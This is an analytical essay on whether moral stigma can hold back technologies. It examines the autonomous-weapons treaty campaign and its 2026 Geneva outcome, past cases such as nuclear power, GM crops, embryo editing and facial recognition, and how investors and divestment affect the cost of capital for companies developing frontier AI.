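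Solovyeva and Hynek are probably right that the *Terminator* imagery made the campaign easier to mock. But their main evidence is that ten years of campaigning had produced no treaty, which could have other explanations. They would need to show that governments refused a ban because the campaign exaggerated, and not because those governments wanted the weapons. The campaigners had also begun to correct the problem. Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge that the campaign's later definition is much closer to reality. It describes a weapon that a person switches on, after which the weapon's sensors determine exactly what it attacks, where and when.

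### What the campaign has achieved

According to Rosert and Sauer, governments almost unanimously credit campaigners with putting autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed the subject since 2014. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on it by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. Such resolutions are not binding, but few arms control proposals attract so little open opposition.

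Support for new law has also grown quickly. In 2020, 30 members of the CCW backed a ban. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from a draft text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), counted over 70. Three months later, the headline of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure. These counts measure slightly different commitments, and being ready to negotiate is easier than accepting a ban, but support has clearly grown.

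The draft text came from a group of government experts that met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so all 128 members of the CCW had agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. They had also agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people must exercise judgement and control over them. The text also covers how to reduce risks and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

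The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a late draft, defines autonomous weapons by function, as Rosert and Sauer recommended. The definition covers any combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. This closes a loophole, since someone nearly always sets them.

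However, American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, had several safeguards deleted from the agreement in a closed session on the last day of the talks. Tan (2026) reports this in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, citing a *Washington Post* investigation. The deleted safeguards included requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, says the changes were made in the final 15 hours. The *Post* relied partly on anonymous sources, but Austria's delegate complained publicly a few days later that "a few delegations" had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

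These expert talks came close to what Solovyeva and Hynek had proposed, and they produced an agreement, which the public campaign had not. But the most reluctant governments removed much of what would have constrained them. Because the public campaign continued alongside the talks, they are an imperfect test of the proposal, but they suggest that a more modest approach also has drawbacks.

### The November 2026 review conference

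The experts could not start treaty negotiations themselves. That decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to finish negotiating binding rules within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes the *Guardian*'s account. A clear majority supported a slower proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the ICRC and Pope Leo XIV also called for binding rules.

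Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued in informal sessions. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

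*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the proposed wording through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome.

| When | What the draft decision would have governments do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
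| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The conference adopted the final version early on 21 November. A group of government experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under the laws of war and report back in 2028. Governments have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and any of them can veto it.

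ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that it might fall short. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners' description fits better, because governments already had an agreed text in September and the conference gave them two more years without obliging anyone to turn the text into law.

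### Stigma, the veto and the war in Ukraine

This result does not prove that the stigma failed, because the consensus rule is enough to explain why the conference did not start treaty negotiations. The same forum could not agree to ban landmines or cluster munitions either, and both campaigns succeeded only after they left it. Under the two-thirds rule that governments used for the landmine treaty, 86 of the CCW's 128 members could have launched negotiations, and the campaign's 98 supporters may well have included that many members. Rosert and Sauer observe that consensus is a Geneva tradition, not a requirement of the convention, and recommend that campaigners press for majority voting. But the governments that benefit from the veto would probably resist this change.

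The veto can explain only part of the difficulty, because governments banned blinding lasers in the same forum in 1995. Few commanders wanted those lasers, but autonomous weapons are in far greater demand because they need fewer people, react faster than a human operator, and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. That last advantage matters a great deal to drone crews in Ukraine. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. It is also rewriting its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which contains some of the safeguards that American diplomats had removed from the Geneva text.

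Demand on this scale would have put pressure on any stigma, as the return of landmines shows. We can therefore learn little from the failure in Geneva about whether autonomy is harder to stigmatize than other military technologies.

Governments' statements about the weapons are better evidence. Price judged the stigma against gas by whether anyone still defended it, and by that test autonomous weapons carry little stigma. In September 2026 Russia's delegate told the other CCW members that the weapons have great advantages and can even reduce war's harm to civilians. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. No delegate would say this about sarin. Russia could say it about autonomous weapons because of the weakness Rosert and Sauer had identified, which is that nobody can yet show that a machine's choice of target is worse than a soldier's. Only the idea of human control has gained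 general respect, and even Russia endorses it in principle.

The supporters of a treaty could still do what Canada did and negotiate among themselves. Rosert and Sauer thought in 2020 that this was premature. They estimated that a new norm needs the backing of about a third of the world's states, including some influential ones, and saw no government willing to lead. The 98 supporters are about half the world's states, and seven governments have now put their names to a proposal. But Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the last hours in Geneva for fear of leaving with nothing, so they were apparently not yet ready to walk out. If they do, they will probably get a stronger text, but without the countries building the weapons, which they will then have to influence through stigma.

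## Has stigma ever held back a profitable civilian technology?

Campaigners against AI would have to restrain something that companies sell and ordinary people use, whereas hardly anyone outside the armed forces would miss landmines or autonomous weapons. Four civilian technologies are closer precedents: nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, human cloning and embryo editing, and facial recognition. Opponents condemned each as wrong, not just expensive or unsafe, and companies or researchers withdrew from all four, at least for a while. But condemnation was never the only pressure, so it is hard to tell how much of the withdrawal it caused.

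### Nuclear power in the United States

The nuclear taboo did not extend to power stations, but the movement against weapons tests gradually became a movement against reactors. Local residents and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, fought a plant planned at Bodega Bay in California, and the utility dropped it in 1964. By the early 1980s, more Americans opposed new reactors than supported them. Utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45% of the capacity they had ever ordered, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983).

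Piazza and Perretti (2015), in *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, asked why some utilities finished their reactors while others gave up, although all faced the same oil shocks and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They began with 253 reactors that the federal regulator had approved. Because they wanted to study companies' own decisions, they excluded reactors completed before 1970 and those that a state government or court had stopped, which left 214 reactors.

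The study classified about 5,700 *New York Times* articles on civilian nuclear power as positive, negative or neutral. It used the share of negative articles over the previous three years to measure the intensity of stigma, and the total number of articles to measure media exposure. It then estimated how each factor changed the chance that a reactor would be cancelled, allowing for the reactor's size and type, the time since its approval, fuel prices and whether the Three Mile Island accident had happened yet.

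When stigma rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, utilities became about 13 percentage points more likely to cancel a reactor. (Piazza and Perretti call this a change in the odds, but their coefficients fit a change in probability.) The effect ranged from 5 to 20 points and was weakest when newspapers covered nuclear power most. Snoeren writes in *When Too Much Is Too Much*, a summary for Piazza and Perretti's university, that the effect could even turn negative. Piazza and Perretti think readers got used to the criticism and stopped reacting to it.

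Utilities with a larger share of nuclear plants were also less likely to cancel. Piazza and Perretti suggest that these companies saw nuclear power as part of their identity, but a simpler explanation is that they had more to lose. The study found only that these utilities cancelled less in general. It did not test whether they responded less to stigma.

The measure of stigma has two weaknesses. First, one of the articles that Piazza and Perretti give as an example of negative coverage is bad business news rather than moral condemnation. It reports that experts expected reactor construction to end because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. Second, the measure has the same value for every reactor in a given year, so it could reflect anything else that changed from year to year, and the study does not control for interest rates or forecasts of demand. Piazza and Perretti tried to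 check whether costs explained their results, but they could estimate costs for only 84 reactors, ten of which utilities had cancelled. The estimated cost of building the cancelled reactors was about 8% higher. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only ten cancellations, it would have had to be very large to be significant.

Protests are better evidence in one respect, because they happened near some reactors and not others. In *Claim Specialization, Tactical Diversity and the Protest Environment*, Piazza and Wang (2020) studied planned reactors and the antinuclear protests near them between 1960 and 1995. Piazza's dissertation gives the raw counts for 241 reactors.

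| Within 100 miles of the planned reactor | Completed | Cancelled | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protest | 99 | 30 | 23% |
| At least one protest | 30 | 82 | 73% |
| No nuclear accident | 101 | 89 | 47% |
| At least one nuclear accident | 28 | 23 | 45% |

The gap between 23% and 73% probably overstates what protesters achieved. Utilities finished some of the reactors before protests became common, when demand for electricity was still growing fast. Piazza and Perretti also found that, once they allowed for other factors, reactors in states with more protests were if anything less likely to be dropped.

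Piazza and Wang mainly studied which protests worked. Cancellations were more likely after protests that used several tactics and kept to nuclear power. Some activists wanted to link the cause to socialism, workers' rights or gay rights, and the industry used this to question their motives. Protests also did worse in places where many other causes competed for attention, and disruptive tactics did not help. Success seems to have encouraged the movement, since Piazza and Perretti (2020), in *Firm behavior and the evolution of activism*, found that antinuclear protest increased after a utility cancelled a reactor.

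Utilities mostly blamed economics. They said that lower forecasts of demand had contributed to about half of the 100 cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, changing regulation to 37 and cheaper alternatives to 18, often giving several reasons for one reactor. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out that about 40% of cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3%. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for anyone borrowing to build a plant that would earn nothing for ten years.

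But stigma and cost were linked. Brookings (2016) describes how opponents delayed plants in court and regulatory hearings until rising costs made the plants impossible to justify. According to *The Impact of Social Activism on Corporate Nonmarket Performance*, utilities that attracted protests did worse when they asked regulators to approve higher electricity prices. GAO's audit for Congress, *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), listed doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power among five main reasons for cancelling or delaying power plants.

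Nuclear power would probably have shrunk even without stigma, because utilities cancelled 39 coal, oil and gas units in the same years. Stigma raised the cost of an already expensive technology and may have determined whether marginal projects went ahead. Giving up was also fairly easy for the companies, because they could burn coal instead and regulators usually passed most of the roughly $10 billion already spent on cancelled reactors to customers and taxpayers, not shareholders.

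In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider". That remained broadly true for decades. *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the government is now lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed plants, including one at Three Mile Island. All three had closed largely because their electricity cost too much. Technology companies have now agreed to pay extra for electricity from two of them to run data centres. If stigma had been the main obstacle, a higher price would not have brought the plants back so easily.

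### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European shoppers did not reject GM food at first. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling paste labelled as made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary paste, and customers bought about 1.8 million tins over the next three years.

In March 1996, however, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn American exporters began shipping GM soybeans to Europe mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could no longer choose. Greenpeace and other groups condemned GM crops as unnatural, as a danger to wildlife and as a way for the American company Monsanto to control farming. Newspapers called the products "Frankenstein food". The beef scandal had nothing to do with GM crops, but because of it people distrusted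 officials who said their food was safe.

The supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998. By the end of 1999 nearly all the large British chains had done the same, and so had the British arms of the food manufacturers Unilever and Nestlé. In a 2004 article on the campaign, the sociologist Rachel Schurman attributed this to the structure of the industry, in which a few chains sold most of Europe's food and competed for customers' trust. GM soya was a cheap ingredient that shoppers never saw, so a chain lost little by replacing it, while a chain that kept it could lose customers to a rival that advertised itself as GM-free. Campaigners therefore needed to persuade only a minority of shoppers, as long as it was large enough to worry a supermarket.

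Governments acted at about the same time. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 to May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing ingredients, and together they had enough votes to do so. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused undue delay. By then the EU had ended the freeze and adopted the stricter rules, which require a label on food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient is GM.

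The freeze hurt seed companies and American maize growers most. American officials estimated that the growers lost about $300 million a year in exports. European farmers gave up a possible gain, but most had never grown the crops and could keep planting ordinary seed. Shoppers noticed no difference, because the first GM crops resisted weedkillers or insects and had no benefit for the people eating them.

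GM medicines met no comparable resistance. European diabetics have injected insulin from modified bacteria since the 1980s, and no campaign has succeeded in stigmatizing it. The technique is similar and the public is the same, but patients can see that they benefit directly. This comparison is some evidence against the view that Europeans object to genetic modification as such.

The change has lasted more than 25 years. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, almost all of it in Spain and Portugal. In 2015 the EU let governments opt out of growing GM crops, and seventeen countries and parts of two others did. The German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012, and Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe the following year. Reviews of the safety research, including the EU's own, repeatedly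 found that GM crops were no riskier in themselves than conventional ones, but these findings did not bring GM foods back to the shelves.

Even so, European livestock eat GM crops every day. The EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, most of them GM. Meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on them need no GM label. Farmers would have found this feed costly to replace, and shoppers could not see it. Elsewhere, farmers plant GM crops on roughly 200 million hectares.

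Newer gene-editing techniques can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The EU's highest court decided in 2018 that the GM rules also cover such plants. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to relax the rules for these plants.

| | Plants with limited edits that conventional breeding could also have produced | Other edited plants |
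|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | None of the kind that GM crops need | As for GM crops |
| Labelling | Seeds only, not food | Food as well |
| National bans on growing them | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or make an insecticide do not qualify for the lighter treatment. Campaigners attacked these same traits in the 1990s, so the old stigma still shapes the new law. Under the agreement, all edited plants remain subject to the GM rules during a two-year transition. Supporters of the change mostly talked about drought, pesticide use and competition from abroad, and avoided defending the older GM crops.

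This is the best evidence that condemnation can keep a profitable product out of a large market. Law and stigma are hard to separate here too, since labels made GM ingredients visible and gave shops a reason to avoid them. But both the freeze and the labelling rules followed a public campaign and, unlike with nuclear power, no rise in costs or fall in demand explains the retreat.

### Human cloning and embryo editing

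In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from the cell of an adult sheep. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans. Critics said that a cloned child would be a manufactured copy of someone else, and that trying to make one would be reckless, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries outlawed reproductive cloning, or cloning to produce a baby.

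A worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning failed because governments disagreed about whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research. The United States was among those that wanted the broader ban, but Britain and others allowed such research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34. The US Congress had the same dispute and passed no ban, so no federal law forbids reproductive cloning. In 2002 a company run by a religious sect said it had produced a cloned baby, but it offered no evidence.

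The restraint therefore doesn't depend on law alone, but it required giving up very little. Infertile couples could already use donated sperm or eggs, and few people wanted a clone. Most doctors would also have refused because of the medical risks, whatever they thought about human dignity. Companies do clone pets, for about $50,000 a dog, and have stayed in business despite some criticism.

Editing an embryo's genes is a harder test, because more parents might want it. The child would pass the change on to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had prepared promotional videos and evidently expected praise, and a Chinese state newspaper briefly praised the experiment. Within days, more than a hundred Chinese scientists had signed a letter calling it crazy, and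 the organizers of the conference where he spoke called it irresponsible. The procedure was unnecessary, because clinics can already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. He lost his university post, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In 2019, several pioneers of gene editing called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes only, which protected the part of the field that made money. The proposal did not cover treatments that edit a patient's own cells without affecting future children. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first of these, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023, and it costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States. Like the chemical companies that supported the ban on poison gas, the gene-editing industry had good reason to condemn a practice that it did not sell and that could discredit the rest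 of its work.

A 2020 survey of 106 countries by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. Congress has barred the American drug regulator from considering applications since 2015. Governments have made one related exception. In 2015, Britain legalized replacing a mother's faulty mitochondria, small structures with their own DNA, with a donor's. Doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight children had been born this way. Parliament approved the technique despite the stigma on "designer babies", after debating it openly as a way to prevent terrible diseases.

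By late 2025, at least three American start-ups wanted to edit human embryos, work whose publicity would probably have put investors off a decade earlier. One of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million from backers including the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another, Manhattan Genomics, was co-founded by Cathy Tie, who had been married to He Jiankui. Both companies said they aimed to prevent inherited disease and would start with research, not pregnancies.

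The commercial prospects of embryo editing are uncertain because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can instead have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. American companies already sell such tests, and some also offer predictions of intelligence. Embryo testing reduces the pressure to allow editing, but it also gets parents used to choosing their children's genes, which may weaken the objection to editing over time.

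### Facial recognition

Many people unlock their phones with facial recognition without concern, but campaigners in the United States condemned its use by police to compare a stranger's face with a database of photographs. They called this a tool of mass surveillance and racial injustice. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, but a US government study in 2019 found that many identification programs also produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces.

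In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its police and other departments to use facial recognition. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, protests against police racism spread across the country. Within a few days in June, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition program for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until there was a national law governing it. Boston banned its use by city officials later that month, and Portland, Oregon, went further in September by also restricting its use by shops and other private businesses.

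The companies gave up very little. A sheriff's office in Oregon that was one of Amazon's best-known police customers had paid roughly $10 a month for the service. Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI kept selling to the police. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from social media without asking anyone. It had few other products and no reputation with consumers to protect, so it had little reason to leave the market. Police who lost one supplier could turn to another, so stigma did more to move the technology from one company to another than to restrain it.

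Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft tightened its terms in 2024. But an inventory the US Justice Department published in early 2024 listed an FBI project that used Rekognition. In 2023 IBM took a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance.

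The city bans have also weakened. New Orleans adopted one in 2020 and relaxed it in 2022, when officials were worried about violent crime. That same year, Virginia replaced a near-ban on local police use with a set of conditions. Police in San Francisco got around their city's ban by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them, the *Washington Post* reported in 2024. By 2025, American immigration officers were identifying people in the street with a phone app, and the British government was buying more vans with live facial recognition cameras.

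Campaigners have still made some lasting gains. Around twenty American cities and counties passed bans on facial recognition, and many of them remain. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 because of a false match, and in 2024 the city agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from building databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

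The argument about errors was persuasive in 2020 but has weakened as the programs have improved. Rosert and Sauer identified this risk for autonomous weapons. An objection to surveillance would apply even to a perfect program, perhaps more strongly, but it has had less effect in the United States, where police can point to murderers and missing children they have found.

### Conditions that recur

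| | Nuclear power, US | GM crops, EU | Cloning and embryo editing | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people condemned | Reactors as a danger to the public | Unnatural food and corporate control | Manufacturing children | Police surveillance and racial bias |
| Who lost money | Mostly customers and taxpayers | Seed companies and American growers | Hardly anyone | Vendors, very slightly |
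| Substitutes | Coal and gas | Ordinary crops | Donors and embryo testing | Other vendors, ordinary detective work |
| What changed | No new orders, about half of reactors cancelled | Shops withdrew, approvals stopped | Bans and professional condemnation | Vendor pauses and city bans |
| Did it last? | For decades, now reversing | Yes, with gene editing partly excepted | Yes, but start-ups are testing it | Only in part |

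The organizations that withdrew all lost little money by doing so. Supermarkets had thousands of other products to sell, and police customers were a tiny part of Amazon's business. Companies that depended on the technology, such as Monsanto and Clearview, stayed and fought. Similarly, Piazza and Perretti found that utilities with a larger share of nuclear plants were less likely to cancel. Stigma seems to work best on firms for which the condemned business is a sideline, so it can leave the technology to the firms that care least about public opinion.

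People who used the technology either had a good substitute or gained little from it. Where they gained a lot, as with insulin and phones that recognize their owners, the stigma never spread to those uses. Campaigners against a product that millions of people already find helpful would have to persuade them to give up something they value, which campaigners in these cases rarely had to do.

The successful campaigns also needed relatively few allies. A handful of supermarket chains and five governments were enough to keep GM crops out of most of Europe, though opinion polls never showed that every shopper cared. Scientists, clinics and funding bodies could block embryo editing without much help from the public. But American police departments are numerous and buy from many suppliers, so nobody could refuse the technology on behalf of them all.

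Stigma lasted longest where someone had to act to undo it. A GM crop can't be grown in Europe until governments approve it, and embryo editing stays out of American clinics as long as Congress keeps renewing its ban. The vendors' promises on facial recognition had no such protection, because a company could reinterpret them whenever a large enough contract was on offer. Campaigners would therefore do well to turn public disgust quickly into a rule that requires permission before the technology is used.

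Even the lasting restraints were mostly regional. American and Brazilian farmers planted GM crops while Europeans refused them, and France went on building reactors after American utilities had stopped ordering them. Only reproductive cloning and embryo editing have stayed off the market everywhere. Hardly anyone wanted a clone, and most couples who might want editing can have their embryos tested instead.

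## How do companies and investors respond to stigma?

Supermarkets, Amazon and many nuclear utilities could drop a condemned business because they had others. But a company with many businesses may also attract less condemnation, and so have less reason to drop any of them. Several of the largest AI developers have many businesses. Their investors might still restrain them if condemnation made it harder to raise money. Most of the evidence on diversification and fundraising comes from the arms, tobacco and oil industries.

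### How breadth protects a company

Some arms makers attract far more public disapproval than others. Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, tried to explain why with a statistical and qualitative study of the global arms industry from 1996 to 2007. He measured disapproval by the amount of negative evaluation each company received.

He found that belonging to a stigmatized category does not automatically bring a company disapproval. Companies that belonged to several categories, which he calls category straddling, received less disapproval because their audiences paid less attention to the stigmatized one. Boeing, for example, makes both missiles and airliners, and few airline passengers think of it as an arms maker.

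Straddling also made favourable opinions less favourable, so a diversified company loses some admiration as it gains protection. How much protection it gains depends on which categories people have in mind, and for the arms industry these changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Managers can also influence this by entering other industries or selling to different customers.

Google sells advertising, cloud computing and phone software as well as AI models, so a campaigner who calls it a reckless AI company has to compete with everything else people know it for. A company that sells only AI models lacks this protection, because a condemnation of frontier AI applies to its whole business.

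The comparison with arms makers is limited, though, because Google has put AI into its search engine, advertising and cloud services, whereas Boeing's missiles are separate from its airliners. If AI itself became shameful, Google's other products might remind people of the stigma instead of distracting them from it. Vergne's result for 2001 suggests that a shocking event could quite suddenly change how people classify such companies, but we can't infer the direction of the change from it.

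Companies under attack sometimes leave a stigmatized industry. In *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, Durand and Vergne (2015) found that arms makers were more likely to sell arms businesses after the media attacked them or their peers. Attacks on the company itself had the largest effect. Durand and Vergne think such companies would rather sell assets than defend themselves in public, because a defence would draw attention to their being in the industry.

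A missile factory usually keeps running after a company sells it, and American police could likewise turn to other suppliers of facial recognition. Google could hardly sell its AI research and keep a search engine that depends on it. Large AI developers are therefore protected by having many businesses, but they can't easily give up AI the way diversified companies gave up the businesses that earlier campaigners targeted.

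A company that sells only AI cannot leave the industry either, so we should expect it to resist stigma, as cigarette makers did. Aranda, Vaara and colleagues (2025) traced that resistance through American media coverage of tobacco from 1980 to 2016 in *Discursive struggles and contested stigma extensions*. They used software to sort the articles by topic, then studied each side's arguments. The two sides argued mostly about whether smoking was harmful until 1992, then about who was responsible for the harm until 2010, and then about new norms. The companies contested every step, and the stigma was still partial after 37 years.

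Aranda and colleagues also distinguish event stigma, which follows a single scandal and tends to fade, from core stigma, which attaches to what an organization does every day. A data leak or a chatbot scandal would give an AI company event stigma. Opponents of frontier AI want core stigma. That took decades to build against tobacco, even though American health officials formally blamed smoking for lung cancer in 1964.

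### Which critics affect share prices?

*The disparate economic outcomes of stigma* (Sadri, Piazza and colleagues, 2023) compared media condemnation of arms makers between 1998 and 2016 with the companies' cumulative abnormal returns. An abnormal return is the part of a share's price change that overall market movements don't explain. If the market rises by 1% in the days after a critical report, and the shares of a company that normally moves with the market fall by 1%, the cumulative abnormal return is about −2%.

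Condemnation could lower share prices, particularly when the critics had recognized authority to judge the kind of fault they alleged. Charities and the media had this authority for harmful behaviour, politicians for illegal behaviour, and investors and other businesses for unethical affiliations. On this evidence, a charity trying to lower an AI company's share price would do better to document injuries and leave accusations of lawbreaking to legislators.

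When a politician accuses an arms maker of bribery, shareholders also learn that a fine or a cancelled contract has become more likely. They might sell for that reason alone, even if the bribery doesn't trouble them, so a fall in the share price does not show that investors were ashamed of the company. Campaigners may not care why the price fell, but the reason matters for predicting whether a campaign can sway investors on moral grounds when the company's profits are safe.

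### Do shunned companies pay more for capital?

Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies have long been profitable, but some investors refuse to own them. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, found that pension plans and other institutions sensitive to social norms held fewer of these "sin stocks" than mutual funds and hedge funds did. If many investors refuse to buy a share, its price should be lower, and those who do buy it will get the same profits for less money.

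Stock returns seemed to fit the idea that stigma raises a company's cost of capital. NYU Stern's *New Study Finds That Investors Gain 2.5% a Year*, a press release from Kacperczyk's university, reports that sin stocks earned 2.5% a year more than comparable shares between 1926 and 2006, after adjusting for risk. Investors who avoided sin stocks gave up that extra return. The companies paid more for capital, because the return that investors demand is also a company's cost of capital. A company whose investors demand 10% a year should reject a project that will earn 9%.

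Others doubt that shunning caused the higher returns. Alpha Architect (2016), an investment firm's research blog, presents a reanalysis by Adamsson and Hoepner, who attribute the higher returns to the tendency of small companies to outperform large ones. When they gave larger companies more weight, the premium for gambling companies disappeared. When they also allowed for differences between small and large companies within the same sector, the premium for sin stocks as a whole disappeared, worldwide and in the United States.

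Sin stocks nevertheless earned unusually high returns from 2009 to 2018. In 2017, David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi offered another explanation, that sin companies tend to be very profitable and invest cautiously, and that such companies do well in any industry. Tobacco companies also faced lawsuits that might have ruined them, and their investors probably wanted compensation for that risk. The evidence that sin stocks earned high returns is therefore stronger than the evidence that disapproval caused those returns.

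Even if disapproval raised cigarette makers' cost of capital, it did not leave them short of money, because they earned far more cash than they needed to invest and seldom had to ask shareholders for more. A higher cost of capital hurts most when a company has to raise a lot of new money, so AI developers are more vulnerable to it than tobacco companies are.

### How much can divestment change?

Campaigners often ask investors to divest, which means selling their shares in a condemned company. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) argues that this usually achieves very little. An investor who sells existing shares sells them to another investor, so no money leaves the company. The buyer probably cares less about the company's conduct than the seller did, so shareholders may put less pressure on its managers than before.

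Divestment can still work indirectly. To attract buyers, the sellers have to accept a lower price, which raises the company's cost of capital and may make some of its projects not worth pursuing. Berk and van Binsbergen derive an approximate formula for this effect:

rise in the cost of capital ≈ M × D × S/(1 − S) × (1 − ρ²)

M is the extra yearly return investors expect from shares over a safe investment, and D is the fraction of the stock market's value made up by the condemned companies. S is the fraction of investors' wealth held by people who refuse to own those companies. ρ is the correlation between the returns of condemned and acceptable shares, and equals 1 if they always move in step. Strictly, the result is how much the condemned companies' cost of capital rises relative to other companies'.

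S/(1 − S) appears because someone has to own the shares that the objectors sell. If investors with 20% of the wealth refuse to hold the condemned shares, the rest have to hold 1.25 times as many as before, and five times as many if investors with 80% refuse. They want a higher return because their savings are now less diversified.

The extra return that buyers of condemned shares want depends on 1 − ρ², the portion of those shares' risk that is not shared with other shares. If oil shares always rose and fell exactly with the rest of the market, an investor could swap other shares for them without taking on new risk, so sellers would find buyers at almost the same price.

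The table applies the formula with M at 6%. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. The first three rows use Berk and van Binsbergen's inputs, and the fourth raises the share of objectors to the level at which the two think divestment would start to matter.

| Case | D | S | ρ | Rise in the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies outside FTSE4Good, an ethical share index | 27% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
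| Only companies that no socially conscious fund holds | 18% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |
| The highest estimate of ethical investors' wealth | 27% | 33% | 0.93 | About 11 basis points |
| Four-fifths of investors refuse | 27% | 80% | 0.93 | About 88 basis points |

The same calculation for AI needs invented but plausible numbers. Suppose that the companies developing frontier AI make up 25% of the stock market, that investors with 10% of all wealth refuse to own them, and that their shares have a correlation of 0.85 with the rest of the market. The rise in the cost of capital is then 6% × 0.25 × (0.10/0.90) × (1 − 0.85²) = 0.046%, or 4.6 basis points.

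It would be an extraordinary success for a campaign to persuade the owners of a tenth of the world's wealth to stop investing in a quarter of the stock market. Even then, a company that previously wanted a $10 billion data centre to earn $1 billion a year would want it to earn about $1.005 billion, and it would not cancel many data centres over that difference.

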